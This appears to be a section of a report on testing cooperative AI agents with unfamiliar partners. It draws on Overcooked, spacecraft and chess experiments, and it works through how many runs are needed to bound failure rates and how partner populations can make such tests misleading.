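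In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe different ways to play a game, such as a cook who specialises in bringing onions to the pot, and turn each description into a program that could serve as a training partner. They tested agents in *Overcooked* with scripted partners that none of the agents had trained with. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents scored zero with their worst partner. Agents trained with *PopGen*'s programs averaged 31.2 with theirs, but the standard deviation over five training runs was 44.6, so at least one run must have scored far below the average. A developer should therefore test the exact agent that will be released, since another run of the same method may perform differently.

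The worst result may also be bad luck. If 20 partners all succeed 90% of the time and each plays ten games, there is a 77% chance that at least one succeeds in seven or fewer. The developer should retest the agent with its worst partners on new tasks before concluding that it can't work with them.

### How many runs a test needs

If an agent fails with probability *p* in each run, it gets through *n* independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability drops to 5%. For 300 runs:

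(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.01

If 300 runs produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 1%. For *n* runs without a failure, this bound is about 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs. One failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%.

The bound applies only to the partners and tasks in the test, in the proportions used there. If the 300 runs consist of ten with each of 30 partners, the average failure rate across these partners is at most about 1%, but the bound for any single partner is 26%. If the agent fails 10% of the time with one partner, there is a 35% chance that ten runs with that partner will show no failures. To get a 1% bound for each partner, the developer would need about 300 runs with each, or 9,000 in total.

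The runs also have to be independent. Repeating one task 300 times gives little evidence about other tasks, and runs that share a memory or a broken tool may succeed or fail together. Someone has to confirm each result rather than rely on the agent's report.

### How tests can mislead

Test partners are often too similar to the training partners. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) trains an agent with 16 partners and tests it with 16 new ones made by the same procedure. Such a test can show that the agent hasn't just memorised individual partners, but the agent may still depend on how the partners were made.

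Simmons and colleagues measured this dependence in their spacecraft game. Fictitious Co-Play agents scored 280 with new partners made by their own training procedure and about 48 points less with partners made in other ways. The conventional partners also resembled each other. Within each conventional group, the standard deviation of an agent's scores across partners was 7 to 29 points, compared with over 100 among the slow, inattentive partners.

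A large population can still contain only one strategy. In the *Overcooked* test by Teiletche and colleagues, nearly all the partners from self-play mostly fetched onions. The agents that trained with them almost never learned to fetch onions themselves and failed when a new partner left this job to them. When Teiletche and colleagues varied their own population, agents trained with one or two distinct partners always scored about zero with at least one test partner. With three or more distinct partners, the worst score was markedly higher.

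When the partners are language models, a developer should also compare which tasks they fail, because testing with 20 models that fail the same tasks gives little more information than testing with one.

Simulated weakness can also differ from real weakness, so two partners with the same rating can need different help. In the chess experiments, Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia with a weakened version of another program, Stockfish, that plays at about the same level but makes different moves. Expector and Attuned, which had beaten Leela with Maia as their partner, both fell to 44%.

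Partners modelled on people have the same problem. Simmons and colleagues compared 20 human players with their slowed simulated partners on 22 features of play. The slowed partners played more like people than unrestricted agents did, but their distance from people was still about 3.5 times the distance between two groups of people. People took 286 milliseconds to correct a tilt, while the slowed partners took 131. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that even models trained on human play didn't cover all the ways people divided the cooking and the deliveries.

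Simulated partners are still useful despite these differences. Fictitious Co-Play and State-Blocked Coordination each ranked first with simulated partners and then with people. Simmons and colleagues note that researchers rarely test directly whether cross-play rankings hold with people, and plan to do so with 100 participants. For testing a language-model agent, weak models are better partners than a strong model told to act like a beginner, because the strong model may make only stereotypical beginner mistakes.

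A test can also become outdated when a developer replaces the agent's model, a partner's model, or the instructions and tools of either. The owner should record the versions tested and repeat the test after a change. A short retest with the worst partners is a reasonable first check, but it catches only large changes, since 30 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%. If partners can change without notice, even a recent test does not justify removing the safety margin.

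Each time the developer adjusts the agent after seeing its results with the test partners, those partners become a little more like training partners and less useful for testing. Some partners should therefore stay unused until the final test before release.
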